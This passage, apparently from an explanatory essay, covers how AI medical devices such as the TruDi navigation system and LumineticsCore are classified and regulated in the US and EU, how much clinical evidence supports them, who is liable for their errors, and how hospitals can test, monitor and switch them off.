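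LumineticsCore would be high-risk under this test because the AI is the device. For a navigation system like TruDi, the classification may depend on the feature. The amendment narrows "safety component" to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or property. An alert that an instrument is near the eye has that purpose. Software that suggests the shortest route to a target might count only as user assistance, but Taylor Wessing notes that such features remain high-risk if their failure would endanger health, and a wrong route through the skull base could do so.

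| Scheme | TruDi | LumineticsCore |
|---|---|---|
| US class | II | II |
| International grid | Probably II of IV, if it applies | III of IV |
| ISO 14971 | Rare harm, possibly fatal | More common harm, usually less severe |
| EU AI Act | High-risk for alerts, probably for routes | High-risk |

Device makers lobbied to leave the EU AI Act's high-risk regime. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) for a single set of rules under the existing device regulations. Only machinery got an exemption, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Device makers may still succeed, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal for reforming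 those regulations, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German TÜV association, which represents testing bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Testing bodies earn money from assessments, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

### The FDA's new grid

In August 2026 the FDA put forward another grid, for generative AI. One axis has four levels for what the software does: giving information, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* compares the grid to ISO 14971, on the grounds that less oversight makes harm from an error more likely.

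The second axis corrects the flaw in the international grid. TruDi isn't generative, but on this axis it would rank near the top whatever the patient's illness. The first axis is less convincing for surgery, because it puts a navigation display on the lowest step for only giving information, even though a surgeon who can't see behind the bone may have no way to check that information. Safety depends on whether the clinician can catch an error in time, and a device's formal independence is only a rough guide to that.

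Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how its grid relates to Classes I to III or how much testing each part would require. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is for discussion and proposes no policy change.

### Does the evidence follow the risk?

If regulators matched their demands to the stakes, we would expect the devices that can do the most harm to have the best evidence. In the broadest check so far, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, Lunde and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

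| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, stroke, readmission to hospital and quality of life. Twenty-five enrolled 500 people or fewer, and industry sponsored 32. The count of 34 may be too high, since the review's table lists four of the trials as retrospective.

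The review also probably misses some good evidence. It found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it could overlook a trial that began after clearance. It also defines patient outcomes strictly, so it might exclude the Swedish mammography trial's count of cancers that appeared between screenings, even though that result is useful to anyone deciding whether to use AI in screening. The review has no comparison group of devices that don't use AI, so it can't show that AI devices are less well tested than others.

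The researchers sorted the devices by specialty but not by risk class, which would have shown little because nearly all were in Class II. Registered trials covered 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices (9.5%), 3 of 1,059 radiology devices (0.3%) and none of the 22 in anaesthesiology, where an error can kill within minutes.

For the two devices classified above, novelty seems to have affected how much clinical evidence the FDA required more than the severity of possible errors did. LumineticsCore had no predicate (a similar device already on sale), so it went through the De Novo route, and its maker tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics before the FDA authorised it in 2018. TruDi's errors can puncture an artery, but because it had a predicate, the FDA cleared versions 2 and 3 without clinical data.

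Surgical devices also rely on their similarity to earlier devices, known as predicates, for clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of the devices had a reported formal clinical trial and 68.6% had a reported retrospective analysis of existing data. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to predicates.

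Lunde and colleagues propose a ladder of evidence:

| Stage | Study | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Before clearance | Test on existing data from varied patients, with their demographics reported | Not given |
| Around clearance | Prospective study in normal clinical work, with safety and usability goals set beforehand | 500 |
| After clearance | Trial at several centres, measuring patient outcomes | 2,000 |

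The order makes sense, but setting the same minimums for every device would repeat the fault of the US classes. A trial of 2,000 patients is a large requirement for a program that labels ultrasound views, yet it is far too small to study rare surgical injuries. The earlier estimate for carotid damage in pituitary surgery was that a trial would need about 19,000 patients. Even if no patient in a 500-person study had a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. For a navigation system, bench tests of particular faults and recordings from thousands of routine operations would probably reveal more than a study of either size.

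### The case against requiring more trials

Many developers and some regulators think that requiring more trials would do harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, but the harm it describes is real. In the earlier rural example, going without the eye program did net harm equivalent to 44 missed cases among 1,000 people, after accounting for the unnecessary trips the program would have caused.

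Software also changes faster than trials can run. If a company updates a program every six months and a trial takes three years, the version tested will be about six updates old when the trial ends. Lunde and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Many of those updates will be minor, such as support for another scanner, and requiring a new trial for each would be unreasonable.

The FDA already partly addresses changes to devices through the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new submission. According to Covington, the agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if there is strong monitoring afterwards.

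Monitoring after sale can replace some of the evidence required before sale when a device's errors are frequent, visible and reversible, because hospitals can count them quickly and few patients suffer before the manufacturer fixes the cause. It works badly for missed tumours, which nobody notices for months, and for arterial injuries, where the first confirmed error may be one that causes a stroke. Regulators need more evidence before sale for devices that risk these errors. Relying on monitoring also requires better information than the FDA now gets from manufacturers' reports.

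### Changes at the FDA in 2026

The FDA says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. A spokesperson for the US health department told Reuters that patient safety is the agency's highest priority. The FDA describes its work on generative AI as part of the Trump administration's effort to speed new medical products to market.

The FDA has lost specialists who assess AI devices. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit were laid off or chose to leave after cuts began in early 2025. The unit's AI scientists tried to "break" the models in devices and advised senior reviewers, some of whom reportedly had no idea how the technology worked. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said that some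 reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The FDA's parent department replied that it is still recruiting. The losses came as the number of AI devices reached a record, but these accounts come from insiders, and nobody has shown that the FDA has cleared more faulty devices as a result.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software, publishing the final version as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, such as programs that read scans or heart traces. Exempt software must also let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from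 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The revision lets companies sell more products without FDA review (McDermott Will & Schulte, *FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). The commissioner at the time wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

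The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician who can review the reasons for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. The experiments on explanations described earlier provide little support for this. Relying on it may do little harm when the condition is mild, but the exemption would be safer if companies had to show that clinicians do catch the software's errors.

The FDA is asking manufacturers for more detail about surgical robots. Its 50-page draft guidance, published in September, covers delays in the system's response, control of the instrument's position, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It also scheduled a workshop for December 2 and 3 on robots that act autonomously or at a distance. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety*.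 TruDi is a navigation display and moves no instruments, so the draft probably doesn't cover it, though many of the same tests would suit it.

The FDA has made finishing its guidance on surgical robots a priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists two other priorities: final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025, and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

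### Who answers for an error

An injured patient in the United States can usually make two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim against the clinician, the patient has to show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided, and that this caused the harm. In a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the patient has to show that the device had a defect in its design or manufacture, or lacked an adequate warning. The hospital may also be liable if, for example, it failed to vet the software or install an update. Its contract with the manufacturer may shift some of the cost between them.

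Courts have seldom accepted a tool's error as a doctor's defense. Hashimoto and colleagues report that judges have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a surgeon who accepts that responsibility falls on the surgeon "at the end of the day" but considers liability for autonomous systems unresolved.

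A device's route to market affects whether a patient can sue its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of a device that has premarket approval. Claims can still succeed if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device cleared through 510(k), because that review mainly concerns equivalence to an older device. The law is less settled for De Novo devices.

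Most patients injured by an AI device can sue the manufacturer, as in the two TruDi suits, because nearly all these devices were cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. For the few devices with premarket approval, the clinician and the hospital may be the only realistic defendants. This makes some sense, since the FDA has examined those devices more closely, but it leaves clinicians answerable for software they could not inspect.

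### How the fear of a lawsuit can distort reliance

Doctors don't know how a jury would judge them for following or overruling AI, but experiments with members of the public give some indication. In 2021, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care were judged no more leniently than those who followed the unusual advice, as Hashimoto and colleagues also note.

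In two experiments published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect. Participants read a short account alone, without witnesses, a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ.

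Even so, a radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to follow up marks that don't warrant it. Suppose a follow-up scan does 19 units of good for a patient who has cancer and one unit of harm for a patient who doesn't. By the treatment formula, the scan is worth doing when the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If the radiologist also fears a lawsuit after overruling a correct mark, and gives that fear a weight of 30 units, the radiologist's own threshold drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 19 + 30), or 2%.

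Any patient whose chance of cancer is between 2% and 5% then gets a scan that does more harm than good on average. Among 1,000 patients with a 3% chance, the scans would do 570 units of good and 970 of harm. Few of the needless scans would lead to a lawsuit, so the radiologist would rarely see evidence that the threshold was too low.

Liability can also make doctors rely on AI too little. If the law protects standard care, a surgeon may follow the software when it agrees with usual practice and ignore it when it recommends something better for an unusual patient. The software would then change few decisions, and patients would lose most of its benefit. The experiment by Tobia and colleagues suggests that jurors may be more tolerant of unusual AI advice than surgeons expect, but surgeons still have little reason to risk being the first to test this in court.

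It would be fairer to judge the doctor's decision by what the doctor could have known at the time, including how often the device is right in such cases and whether a check was available. Doctors could help by recording why they overruled an output, since a note such as "Scar from the 2019 operation" takes a few seconds to write and is a much better defence than no explanation.

### What a hospital can settle before use

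Some of these problems are easier to prevent locally than to resolve in court. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a committee of clinicians, patients and AI specialists to review each tool, keep a list of approved ones, and audit those periodically. They also recommend a senior officer responsible for AI, and certification for clinicians who use particular tools. Surgeons should take part, though a 2026 JAMA article that Congdon quotes describes their role in governing surgical AI as "scattered."

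Local testing comes first, because a program may do worse on a hospital's own scanners and patients. The hospital can run it on old scans with known diagnoses, or run it silently alongside normal work before anyone sees the output. The number of sick patients limits how much either test can show. If a program finds 45 of 50 known cancers, its true sensitivity could be from about 78% to 97%. If six in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, collecting 50 new cases would take more than 8,000 screenings. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results, perhaps through a specialty society, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest for hospitals without the money or staff to test alone.

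The hospital also needs to name someone to monitor performance after launch. For a diagnostic program, that person could compare a random sample of cleared scans with later diagnoses. For navigation, surgeons could record the disagreement at each landmark check. This takes little extra time and would show whether errors grew after an update. The contract should require the manufacturer to announce updates and give the hospital access to the software's logs, which investigators would need after an injury.

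Two people need the power to switch a device off. The clinician using it should be able to stop at any moment without asking permission, and the team should practise working without it. The London pituitary surgeons had to work without their AI twice when it failed to start. The second person, who can switch the device off for the whole hospital, should not be the one who championed its purchase, because that person may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

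The trigger for a hospital-wide shutdown should depend on the stakes. One confirmed, unexplained case of a display showing an instrument several millimetres from its true position is enough to suspend a navigation system until someone finds the cause. If a screening program finds more cancers than it causes radiologists to miss, switching it off after one missed cancer would harm other patients, so the hospital should instead set a maximum miss rate in advance and act when the rate in sampled cases exceeds it.

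Hospitals that build their own AI have no outside manufacturer to hold to account. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. His proposal would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Under any such rules, someone outside the team that built a model should help decide whether it still works.
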